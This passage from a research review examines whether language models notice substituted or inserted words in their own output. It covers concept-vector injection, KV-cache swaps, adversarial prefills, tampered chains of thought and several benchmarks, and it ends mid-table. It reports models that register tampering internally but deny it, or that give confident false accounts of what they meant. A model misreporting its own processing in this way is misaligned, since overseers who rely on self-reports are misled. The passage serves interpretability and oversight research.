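The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on Claude models that Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed a model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and asked which word came to mind. Before the model could answer, Lindsey filled in its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

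That answer alone proves little, because the model could have reached it in two ways. It could have done what anyone with the transcript could do, which is reread the sentence, work out what it would have said, and see that "bread" has nothing to do with a clock. Or it could have consulted what it had computed before the reply began. To tell these apart, Lindsey changed the stored activations without changing the text.

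The change requires a vector for the concept. Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The result, $v$, points roughly towards "bread". Lindsey then added it to the activations at the tokens of the sentence about the clock, in one layer $\ell$ and with strength $\alpha$:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

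The model's earlier activations now look as if it had been about to talk about bread. If the model checks them, it should accept the forced word as its own.

Lindsey ran this on 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge how often the model disowned the word. The injection made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the word less often within a limited range of layers, with the largest effect slightly past the middle of the model. When the model accepted the word, it also invented a reason for having thought of it. In one case it began to justify "bread", recognised that the justification was bizarre, and withdrew it. Lindsey did not count this as a disavowal, because the model had first accepted the word.

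Injecting any concept might make a model more agreeable, so Lindsey also injected the vector for a random other word. The effect depended on the match between the injected concept and the forced word. Injecting "bread" only later, at the tokens of the question about intention, did not have a similar effect, so the vector doesn't simply make the model view bread more favorably. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy the sentence, because the result would not be evidence if the injection had garbled the text.

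The injected vector might still change how the model understands the sentence, so that "bread" seems a natural association when the model works out its answer again. Lindsey describes a range from recomputing the answer from the raw text to looking up a finished intention, and the experiment doesn't show where Opus 4.1 falls in it. It does show that the model uses evidence other than the visible words, because those words were the same with and without the injection.

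The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models in the study. Many of the others showed a smaller effect. For this comparison, Lindsey took each model's best result across all layers and strengths. The best of many noisy measurements will often be above zero even if there is no effect, so the small reductions in the less capable models are weak evidence of one.

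The depth of the effective layer matters for substitutions. Injecting the concept two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 did not work. Since a layer can read from earlier positions only what the layers below it computed there, the model probably reads the stored information before that depth. In the middle layers of Claude models, the Jacobian lens shows abstract concepts more than upcoming tokens. If Opus 4.1 stored its intention to write a seahorse emoji in the same way, the stored state would probably still represent a seahorse and conflict with the horse. A check against the model's final prediction would find no conflict, because the horse would match that prediction.

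This reading is optimistic, because the experiment was much easier than the seahorse case. The forced words were random, while a horse emoji is close in meaning to what the model intended. A fairer test would force "cat" on a model that was about to say "dog". The forced words also came from outside the model, whereas the model's own output layer produces the horse emoji.

### Replacing the stored activations

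A second experiment changes the stored activations more directly. As a model processes a token, each attention layer stores two vectors for it, a key and a value, in memory called the KV cache. At each later position, the layer compares that position's query vector with the keys to determine which values to copy information from. Editing the cache can change the information later positions receive about earlier tokens without changing the text.

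In *From Simulation to Enaction* (May 2026), G. and Lindsey used this technique on Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote eight pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The other named a topic, such as haggis. The instructions told the model that, in half of all cases, researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the question, examine its answer, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

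The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the other prompt in the pair:

| | To cause a false detection | To suppress a true detection |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the text | Think of a food | Think of a food |
| Reply | the model's own choice, such as pizza | begins with "Haggis is", supplied by the researchers |
| Cache at the question's tokens | from "Describe haggis" | from "Describe haggis" |
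| Verdict before the replacement | not prefilled | prefilled |
| Verdict after it | prefilled | not prefilled |

False detections appeared in all eight topics, although the researchers had to try replacing the cache at several different points. Replacing it from the first generated token onwards worked in five topics. They tested suppression only in the five topics where a short prefill of 4 to 15 tokens reliably led to detection. In those topics, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. It fell to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

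The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it. Llama therefore seems to make the comparison when it judges its answer, rather than continuously as it writes. If other models work the same way, a stored intention could go unused until someone asks about it.

Llama's explanations of its verdicts don't reliably describe this process. In one transcript with a prefill, it wrote that its first sentence seemed more poetic than usual. But replacing the cache reverses the verdict without changing the answer's style, so style can't be the whole explanation.

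G. and Lindsey interpret the result as a comparison between the answer and an intention stored at the user's tokens. This interpretation has some support, because Llama's topic is usually settled before it writes anything. Its 50 replies to each open prompt covered far fewer topics than the base model's did. But the replaced cache also contains the question itself. After the replacement, the model's context is in effect a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about pizza, and the model would be correct to label that a mismatch even if it had never formed an intention. The experiment shows that the model compares its answer with something stored at those tokens, but this could be the requested meaning, the intended meaning or both.

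A better-controlled version would use two wordings of the same open request that lead the model to different favourite foods. Swapping their caches would change the stored choice but not what was requested. For the seahorse, an experimenter could keep the cache for the user's tokens and replace only the cache for the model's lead-in, such as "Here it is:", with the one from a reply to a request for a horse. If the model then stopped objecting to the horse emoji, its objection would have depended on its intention, since the request for a seahorse would still be in its context.

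### Surprise and the second pathway

Llama also reacts to foreign text without mentioning it. G. and Lindsey measured this reaction by the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when it spreads probability over many tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Llama's median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies, which means that one token had almost all the probability in at least half of its predictions. Its median on ordinary web text was 1.74. Much of that difference could come from the kind of text, so the researchers also had five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

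The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the effect was absent from the base version. It first appeared after the model learned to imitate example replies, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. This is evidence against the Hacker News conjecture that a model needs reinforcement learning on its own outputs before it can register them as its own. Registering them is, however, a much weaker ability than noticing a substitution.

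Part of the effect comes from surprise. Let $S$ be the surprisal of the token the model has just read and $H$ the entropy of the prediction that came before it. On average, a token that the model samples itself has a surprisal equal to $H$. The researchers found that the change in entropy at the next step, $\Delta H$, roughly follows

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

With made-up values of $a = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, a token four times as surprising as expected would raise the entropy by 30 percent. The measured $a$ was similar for ordinary text and chat, but $\beta$ was strongly negative in chat, so entropy fell even after a token of normal surprisal. The researchers also found directions in the activations that represent the surprise of the latest token. Moving the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy, which shows that the model uses this information.

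A prefill on the wrong topic had the same kind of effect. After the opening "Haggis is", the rest of the reply had higher entropy when the user had asked for any food than when they had asked about haggis, and the same was true in all eight topics. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a choice the model had not yet made.

Another test suggests that the model's spoken verdict doesn't depend on this surprise signal. G. and Lindsey calculated how replacing the cache changed each attention layer's output, then separated the part of that change along the directions that represent surprise and entropy from the rest. Adding only the surprise part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest had the full effect of replacing the cache. The test covers only the directions the researchers had identified, so surprise that the model represents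 in another way could still contribute to the verdict.

This separation matters because a substitute emoji usually causes little surprise, so the entropy signal would probably miss it, as surprisal does. An explicit comparison that doesn't rely on surprise could still catch it. But Llama made that comparison under instructions that warned it about prefills and told it to look for them, which ordinary users don't do.

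### Attention heads that check for a fit

Neither experiment identifies the parts of the model that make the comparison. Lindsey's candidate is a group of attention heads, which are units in an attention layer that move information between positions. Anthropic researchers described these heads in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the color of a banana is yellow. Haiku says yes, but it says no if "yellow" is replaced with "red".

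The researchers expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the color in the question. They found no clear evidence of that. Instead, some heads directly measure how well "yellow" and "banana" fit together. A head determines how strongly one position attends to another by a score,

$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the vector at the position that is looking, $x_k$ the vector at the position it looks at, and $W_{QK}$ a matrix that the model learned in training. If both vectors are sums of simpler features, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. In concordance heads, the pair of banana and yellow raises the score and the pair of banana and red lowers it. In discordance heads, it is the other way round.

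When a concordance head attends strongly to "banana", it signals that the property is plausible, which leads to "yes". A discordance head signals that the statement is false. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one, only in the input to these heads. Haiku's answer changed from yes to no. Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing a no to a yes took a stronger intervention than the reverse, possibly because several properties must all fit for the model to answer yes, while one clear conflict is enough for a no.

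The same heads also work on arithmetic. Haiku accepts 18+5=23 and rejects 18+6=23. At "23", the model has a feature for numbers that are five apart, and in the concordance heads this feature fits with "5" and clashes with "6". Again, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first calculates 23 or 24 and then compares. It checks one property that the right answer must have, much as a person can reject 24×4=1023331 because it is far too large.

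A check that doesn't need the right answer is well suited to cases where the right expression doesn't exist. There is no seahorse emoji for a model to compare with the horse emoji, but the model could still notice that a horse lacks a property the request requires. However, a substitute passes if it has all the properties the heads happen to check, and the nearest available substitute has more of them than any other.

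In the toy model with coordinates (sea, horse, emoji), a head's ability to detect a substitution depends on its matrix $W_{QK}$. Suppose the head attends from the emitted horse emoji, (0, 1, 1), back to the stored state. If $W_{QK}$ multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products, the score is 10 for the plain horse state (0, 5, 5) and 9.67 for the rescaled seahorse state (1.81, 4.83, 4.83), so the head barely distinguishes them. A discordance head could multiply the stored "sea" coordinate by the emitted "horse" coordinate minus the emitted "sea" coordinate. It would score 0 for a horse emoji that the model intended and 1.81 for one that replaced a seahorse. A real seahorse emoji, (1, 1, 1), would also score 0 in the rescaled seahorse state because its "horse" and "sea" coordinates cancel. The head's formula can therefore express the right check, but nobody has looked for a head that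 performs it.

The link to the forced-word experiment is also a conjecture. In the banana question, both parts of the comparison are in the text, but for a forced word, the heads would have to compare the emitted word with an intention that exists only in the activations. Lindsey calls concordance heads a natural candidate for making this comparison but did not test them, and Kamath and colleagues studied a smaller Claude model.

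### Reliability and other models

Lindsey stresses that introspection in these models usually fails and depends heavily on context. The forced-word experiment used a single wording of the question, and the injection puts a model into a state it never encounters in training. The cache experiment used one model, eight simple topics and short answers. In three of the eight topics, the model did not reliably detect short prefills even before the researchers changed anything.

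*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) later applied Lindsey's question about intention to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers supplied a harmful opening for each reply, and the models wrote the rest. On average, the models described 25.3 percent of these replies as intended. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the models had written part of each reply and "yes, I meant that" was therefore partly true.

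When Nguyen and colleagues used openings that were harmless but unrelated to the request, Qwen models claimed the altered replies as their own about as often as they claimed their real ones. Gemma models still told the two apart. So the Qwen models seem to have reacted to harmful content rather than to a mismatch with what they had intended. A model that disowns only harmful text would accept a horse emoji, because it is harmless.

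Models can also detect a prefill by its style. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models for everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that favoured the opposite choice and asked the model whether any of its reply came from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched reply. Rewriting the inserted reasoning with another model made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it. In a separate test on longer transcripts, Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags left by the testing software, and removing the tags changed its detection rate.

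A model would have neither clue for a substitute emoji, because it writes the emoji itself and in its own style. Wang and colleagues studied only behaviour, so their results don't show whether Opus 4.5 also consulted a stored intention. They found that it often returned to its original preference without mentioning the inserted text, which fits the idea that reacting to a mismatch and reporting it are separate abilities. Models also rarely mentioned the insertions unless asked, and how often they notice a changed word without help needs to be measured separately.

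The failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B was of a related experiment, in which Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama with two concepts, love and text in capital letters, and had no success in 400 trials. The replication included no forced replies, so it did not directly test whether Llama can tell intended words from unintended ones.

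Even for injected thoughts, the failure now looks less general. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts. The model reported an injection in 31.7 percent of its coherent replies at layer 30 and 4.3 percent at layer 70, with no false alarms in 50 control trials. The failed attempt injected concepts at layers 70 to 100, so it may have missed the layers where the model is more likely to detect them. It also used a compressed copy of the model and counted a trial as a success only if the model named the concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Llama named the right concept in at most 12.9 percent of trials.

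Some of the positive reports are probably not introspection. Lederman and Mahowald asked the other model in their study, Qwen3-235B, questions whose answer should have been no. At one setting, an injection made it answer in 29 percent of trials that it could feel itself having hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect there. That tendency might explain the whole effect at many other layers.

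When these models detected an injection but named the wrong concept, their guess was usually unrelated to the injected one. Qwen answered "apple" in 74.8 percent of such cases. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. If the same were true of substitutions, a model could flag the horse emoji as wrong but couldn't be relied on to identify a seahorse as the intended meaning. A developer could use the flag to detect the error, but would need another method to find the intended meaning.

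A model can also detect a change and then deny it. In experiments reported in *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, so the injection could affect later answers only through the cache. The model denied in its replies that anything had happened, but the paper reports that the logit lens shows a clear detection signal inside the model, which weakens in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

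A model may therefore detect a substitution internally even when its output doesn't mention it. Another sign of this is the "BUT" that the Jacobian lens showed after prefilled options in replies that went on to defend those options. Reading such signals from the activations might work better for an outside checker than asking the model, if the signals also appear when the model makes the substitution itself.

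### Agents that hear an echo

Much simpler networks can learn to compare an intended message with the one that went out. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small neural-network agents to play a cooperative game. Each agent has a private state, a number from 0 to 2, which it receives only at the start. To score, each agent needs the other's number, and at each of ten steps it can send one of six symbols or stay silent. Sending a symbol carries a small penalty. After each step, the agent receives an echo of its own message, and in a quarter of cases noise has replaced the message with a random symbol.

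The agents started without any language and received no instruction to check the echo, but they learned to do so. When the researchers forced the echo to differ from the message, the agent became about 23 percentage points more likely to send something at the next step. Other agents were trained with an "echo" from a different round of the game, which contained no information about their current message, and they learned to ignore it. The message that followed a mismatch also helped the partner, so it worked as a correction.

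Wu and Xiao could use an agent's internal state to identify the symbol it had chosen with perfect accuracy, but they could identify the symbol that actually went out only 75 percent of the time, about as often as the noise left the message unchanged. The agent therefore keeps a record of its choice and compares the echo with that record. Agents varied a lot in how they responded to a mismatch. Under ordinary noise, three of the ten trained pairs actively repeated corrupted messages, five did so occasionally and two hardly ever, although the detection signal was present in all of them. Agents also reacted less later in the game, when the partner had already identified their number and a correction was no longer worth making.

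Language models are in a similar position, since every token they write becomes part of their input. But the noise in this game changes a symbol after the agent has chosen it, just as Lindsey's forced word replaces whatever the model would have said. The agent's record contains the symbol it chose, so comparing the record with the input catches errors in transmission but not errors of choice. If a language model kept only this kind of record and chose the horse emoji by mistake, it would detect no error because the record and the input would match.

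## How often models notice a changed word in their own output

In most of the experiments on stored intentions, the researchers asked the model about its reply or warned it that someone might have changed the reply. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tests what models do without a hint.

### Replacing every "the"

In each trial, a program replaces every "the" in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as the model writes. The model then continues from the altered text. Each model answers 100 simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. It answers each question once with each of the names of 100 everyday objects in place of "the", and once with "Mandela effect", a popular name for a false memory that many people share, for a total of 10,100 trials per model. Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters. Three language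 models judged the replies by majority vote.

Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 percent of the replies remarked that a word was out of place. Far more of them derailed, which means that they became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word. The derailment rate ranged from 62 to 97 percent. Between 12 and 48 percent still gave the correct answer. One reply can do all three, so the figures overlap:

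| Model | Remarks on the word | Derails | Answers correctly | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 76% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 83% | 38% | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13% | 97% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9% | 66% | 47% | 0.10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 82% | 28% | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 62% | 48% | 0.30 |

Fewer than 0.1 percent of all replies stated that one word had replaced another. The best model did so in 1.3 percent of its replies.

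The last column compares the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement, not counting the inserted word itself, with the average for the same model's unaltered answer. Surprisal rose for all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the typical probability of the model's next tokens fell to about 58 percent of its usual value, and a rise of 0.06 means it fell to about 94 percent.

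Cetoli concludes that every model registers the change internally, whether or not it comments on it. But the size of the rise in surprisal is hard to interpret. The word after "the" is usually a noun and often hard to guess, so surprisal might be above average there even in an unaltered reply. A comparison with the eight tokens after an unaltered "the" would be fairer, and Cetoli agrees that continuing the unaltered text in parallel would be more thorough. Surprisal can also rise without the model recognising the text as its own, because a strange word makes the next one harder to predict in any text.

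Replies from the models with the largest rises in surprisal rarely commented on the changed word. gpt-oss-20b had the largest rise, but only 13 percent of its replies commented on the word. Mistral-Small-24B had the second largest, and 3 percent of its replies did. Qwen2.5-14B had a modest rise, but its replies commented on the word most often. A developer who relied on the replies to catch these changes would therefore miss most of them, even though the words are absurd in context.

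When models do object to a changed word, their explanations are often wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, asked how many days there are in a week, answered seven and began a new sentence with "The", which the program changed to "Rowboat". The model then wrote, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" But the program had inserted "Rowboat", and the model had begun its sentence with "The", not "That's all". Other replies blamed a typo in the user's question or presented the word as a joke. A checker that asks a model what it meant could also get a confident but false answer.

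Some repairs came without an explanation. After a program changed "The" to "Canoe", Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra." The intended answer evidently survived the change, though the model still had the question about Australia's capital in its context and could have answered it again.

The phrase "Mandela effect" might have given models a clue that something was wrong with their memory of the text. It raised the overall rate of remarks from 16 to 22 percent, but it raised derailment more, from 78 to 89 percent. Its effect varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-14B remarked on it in 78 percent of replies and Qwen2.5-72B in only 10 percent. Model size didn't predict how often a model remarked, and in the two matched pairs of models, those trained for reasoning remarked only slightly more often.

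The benchmark probably derails models more often than a single wrong word would, because the program keeps replacing "the" while the model tries to recover. One attempted correction came out as "a small typo in hammock". In reasoning models, the program also alters the reasoning before the answer. Because "the" has little meaning of its own, the benchmark mainly measures whether models notice nonsense, whereas a substitution check has to notice a sensible word with the wrong meaning.

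### Altered reasoning

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four large open models notice changes to their chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. They collected the models' working on questions from science, general knowledge and mathematics tests, and altered half of the samples. They then put each sample back as the model's own reasoning, told the model that someone might have changed it, and asked for a yes or no. Always answering "no" would score 50 percent.

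Most results were only modestly better than that, and many were not significantly better. On two of the three question sets, most models did not reliably notice when the second half of their working was missing. Models also had difficulty detecting when all of it had been replaced with another model's working. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance and didn't comment on the changes.

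In another experiment, the researchers told the models that someone had changed one step and asked which one. When the change was an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, success rates on the general-knowledge set ranged from 42.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 89.5 percent for Qwen3-235B. When a step was deleted or paraphrased, every model scored in the low single digits.

The models' failure to notice paraphrases is less worrying than it looks, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning and a check on meaning ought to accept it. A more relevant test replaced the rainforest sentence with one that fit the topic but didn't follow from the argument. When the models had to report such an insertion while continuing their reasoning, accuracy fell below 50 percent for all of them. They had apparently noticed the rainforest sentence because it was off topic, and a substitute expression is rarely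 off topic.

The few successes on subtler changes depended on visible inconsistencies. Kimi K2.5 found a deleted step because the working went from option G straight to option I. It found a paraphrase because every other option used the phrase "This means". Qwen compared the working with the question and noticed that one chain of thought had swapped the labels of the answer options. A reader with the transcript could have found all of these changes. Consistent with this, Napa and colleagues found that models detected changes in another model's reasoning about as well as in their own.

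Models report tampering more often when asked about it than when left to mention it themselves. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models conversations in which another source had written one of the assistant's earlier replies. When the models simply continued the conversation, fewer than 1 percent of their replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about Holocaust denial, an earlier reply was instead about the software LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 100 percent when asked how likely it was that someone had inserted this reply, but when asked only to continue, it ignored the reply and went on with the original subject.

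Letting the model reason before it answers can improve detection further. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered replies) from 72 to 96 percent for text inserted into its visible reasoning. But the improvement may have little to do with what the model intended to say. In 97 percent of the detections in that setting, the model cited odd structure in its explanation, mainly a visible tag marking the start of its thoughts. Opus rarely writes this tag for casual questions.

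### Asking about interference

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) demonstrated another problem with yes-or-no questions in *Detecting the Disturbance*, using Llama 3.1 8B. They added a concept vector to the model's activations at a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO" was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO". A strong injection at the earliest layer raised this difference by 3.19.

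After the researchers corrected for the model's usual preference, this looked like 97.3 percent accuracy. But when they made the same injection and asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the difference rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so the injection made "YES" more likely whatever the question was.

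The correction also makes the effect look larger than it would be for a user. If "YES" and "NO" were the only possible answers, the average shift would raise the probability of "YES" from about 2 to about 32 percent, so the model would still usually answer "NO". Only injections in early layers shifted the answer towards "YES". From layer 8 onwards, injections on average made "YES" slightly less likely.

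Other questions gave better evidence, because a general tendency to say yes can't explain the results. When the researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, Llama chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83 percent of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected concepts in later layers.

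*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) argues that bias does not explain all such reports. It finds that an injected concept activates features in the layers just after the injection, and that these suppress later features that otherwise produce a default "No". This mechanism is absent from the base model. The finding supports the view that the model it studied really detects unusual activations, but does not contradict Hahami and colleagues' result for the small Llama model.

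Both studies changed activations, so their figures don't show how a model would answer if asked about a wrong word. They do show that a fair test of the question "Did you write what you meant?" also requires asking it about correct replies and asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. Asking which of several words is wrong avoids the bias towards yes, but forces the model to choose one even when every word is right.

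How readily a model revises text also depends on who appears to have written it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with its earlier answer when it could see that answer. This tendency largely disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected errors less often in their own replies than in text from outside. Its measure of this gap, the blind spot, was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding "But" or "However" after the error made corrections more likely, so the models often had the knowledge they needed.

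This seems to conflict with the finding that models judge their own reasoning and other models' reasoning about equally well, but the tasks differ. Napa and colleagues asked whether the reasoning had been tampered with, and placed both kinds where the model's reasoning normally goes. *Self-Correction Bench* measured whether models fixed an error. When checking for substitutions, it is probably safer to present the reply as someone else's and ask whether it contains what the user requested.

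### From an inserted scarf to a chosen horse

These results are only indirect evidence about the seahorse emoji, because the experimenters changed the text, whereas the model chooses the horse emoji itself. Even a model that detected tampering perfectly would miss every substitution it made itself, since the correct answer to "Did someone change your reply?" would be no. Asking "Did you mean to write that?" is little better, because the model did select the horse emoji, even if its earlier layers represented a seahorse.

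The rise in surprisal and entropy should mostly disappear, because the surprisal of the most probable token can never exceed the entropy, which is the average over all tokens:

$$-\log p_{\max} \le -\sum_v p_v \log p_v = H$$

If the model splits its probability 50, 30 and 20 percent between a horse, a fish and a dolphin, the entropy is 1.03 and the surprisal of the horse is 0.69. An inserted "scarf" with a probability of one in a million would have a surprisal of 13.8. With the same made-up constants as before, the formula from G. and Lindsey predicts that entropy more than doubles after "scarf" and falls by about 3 percent after the horse. This mechanism alone would therefore never flag a word that the model chose by greedy decoding.

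A model trained to correct itself may still miss a changed word if that word is probable in context. *Reviser* (2026) describes small models that learned to delete tokens they had just written. GPT-2 gave the deleted tokens a median probability of 0.002, compared with 0.085 for the tokens the models kept. A model that mainly deletes improbable tokens would usually keep a probable substitute. However, in roughly 30 percent of deletions, the replacement was no more likely than the deleted token.

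Clues from an unfamiliar style should disappear too. When Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text itself, imitating five of its real replies, its detection rates in three settings fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent to 6, 0 and 0 percent. Derailment should also be rarer, because a horse emoji leaves the sentence grammatical. The repeated attempts at a seahorse are an exception, and they seem to start after the model has noticed the wrong animal.

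A conflict in meaning is more likely to remain when the model reads its output back. A horse is not a seahorse, however probable the horse emoji was, and the word "seahorse" is still in the prompt. The seahorse case may be easier than Cetoli's in this respect, because "the" has hardly any meaning for the model to compare with "scarf". GPT-5 rejected its own unicorn, which shows that models can sometimes use such a conflict without the user prompting them to.

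Wang and colleagues' experiments offer some support for separating meaning from style. Rewriting the inserted text in another model's style multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it by 4.7, while having the text argue against the model's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. Arguing against the preference multiplied the odds that the model would abandon the inserted position by about 32, and style had little effect on this. The 32 is partly a result of how abandonment was measured, because when the inserted position matches the model's preference, the model can abandon it only by giving up that preference. Still, a conflict in content seems more likely to change what the model writes next than to make it report a problem.

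A near synonym in a long contract is harder to notice, because the model would need a stored intention specific enough to distinguish "indemnity" from "insurance". None of the changed-word experiments tested this case.

### Tests with closer words

No study from 2026 appears to have put near neighbours into a chat model's replies on a large scale and counted how often the model noticed. There are a few similar but smaller examples.

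*Learning to Re-Draft* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which revise a whole text instead of writing it from left to right. It includes a children's story in which "dog" replaces one mention of a cat. In a similar story, "dog" replaced "car", and three models each restored "car" in at least four of five trials. A diffusion model processes the words on both sides of the error, and the story mentions the blue car several more times, so restoring the word doesn't require any memory of an intention.

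*Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) gives a GPT-2 example that is closer to a substitution because the model made the error itself. Asked for the capital of Spain, GPT-2 Small wrote, "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain." It had assigned "Barcelona" 1.15 times the probability of "Madrid". The paper proposes scoring each word again using the rest of the sentence as context. But "Madrid" was already an option when the model chose "Barcelona", and a model this small may have had the fact wrong.

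The same difference between inserted and self-made errors matters when training diffusion models to edit their own drafts. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) replaces most of the random wrong tokens in its training data with wrong tokens from the model's own first draft, because these are closer to the errors the model has to correct in use. A benchmark for substitutions could also take most of its wrong words from the model's own drafts.

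An experimenter could take a reply in which the model is about to write a dolphin emoji and insert a whale, a horse or a scarf instead. These could be compared with wrong emojis that the model produced itself, matched for closeness in meaning. If the model noticed an inserted whale but missed a whale it had produced itself, the source of the error would affect whether the model notices it. If it missed both, closeness in meaning would be enough to explain the failure.

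To measure how often a model notices a changed word, an experimenter would have to record each substitution as soon as it occurs and then let the model continue, so that the sample includes substitutions the model goes on to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* instead collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, so their rate of correction was zero by construction. A collection of finished replies that still contain an unmarked substitution would have the same flaw, because it would leave out every reply in which the model noticed the changed word and said so.

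## Converting the output back into a meaning, or looking it up

Language models often miss wrong words in their own replies, and methods for reading their intentions are unreliable. A program can avoid both problems by comparing the finished reply with the user's request. This doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on closed models. But the program has to establish what the reply means, either by converting the text back into a meaning, which is called a round-trip check, or by looking the expression up in an official list.

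### A parser that reads the text back

Researchers at Google built a round trip that a program can run from start to finish. Alberti, Ganchev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models*, start from a request in the form of triples, each of which names two things and the relation between them. One set describes the Chinese astronaut Nie Haisheng:

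- Nie Haisheng | birthPlace | Zaoyang
- Zaoyang | isPartOf | Hubei
- Nie Haisheng | mission | Shenzhou 6

A language model turns the triples into a sentence, such as "Born in Zaoyang city, Hubei, Nie Haisheng participated in the Shenzhou 6 mission." A second model, the semantic parser, receives only the sentence and converts it back into triples. The program then compares the two sets. If $S^*$ is the requested set and $S^+$ is the parsed one, the scores are

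$$P = \frac{|S^+ \cap S^*|}{|S^+|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S^+ \cap S^*|}{|S^*|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, falls when the text adds something, and recall, $R$, falls when it leaves something out. A substitution lowers both. If the sentence named Shenzhou 5 instead, the parser should return two correct triples and one wrong one, and all three scores would be 2/3.

Both models were copies of Google's T5 that the researchers trained further on WebNLG, a collection of triples with matching sentences. They used the comparison in two ways. The simpler one is selection, in which the model writes four versions of the sentence and the program keeps the one with the highest $F_1$. The other is training against a frozen parser. The researchers leave the parser's parameters $\phi$ alone and adjust the writer's parameters $\theta$ to raise the probability that the parser recovers the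 request:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim P(\cdot \mid S^*;\,\theta)}\big[R(S^* \mid W;\,\phi)\big]$$

Here $W$ is the sentence, and $R(S^* \mid W; \phi)$ is the probability the parser assigns to the requested triples. Choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step, so the researchers can't directly calculate how a small change in $\theta$ would affect the parser. Instead, they give the parser the chosen tokens but calculate the adjustment as if it had received the writer's full probabilities. This training happens while the system is in use. For each batch of requests, the system writes sentences and adjusts the writer four times, then keeps the best sentence for each request, so the method requires a lot of computation.

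| Method | $F_1$, familiar topics | $F_1$, partly new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 0.90 | 0.54 |
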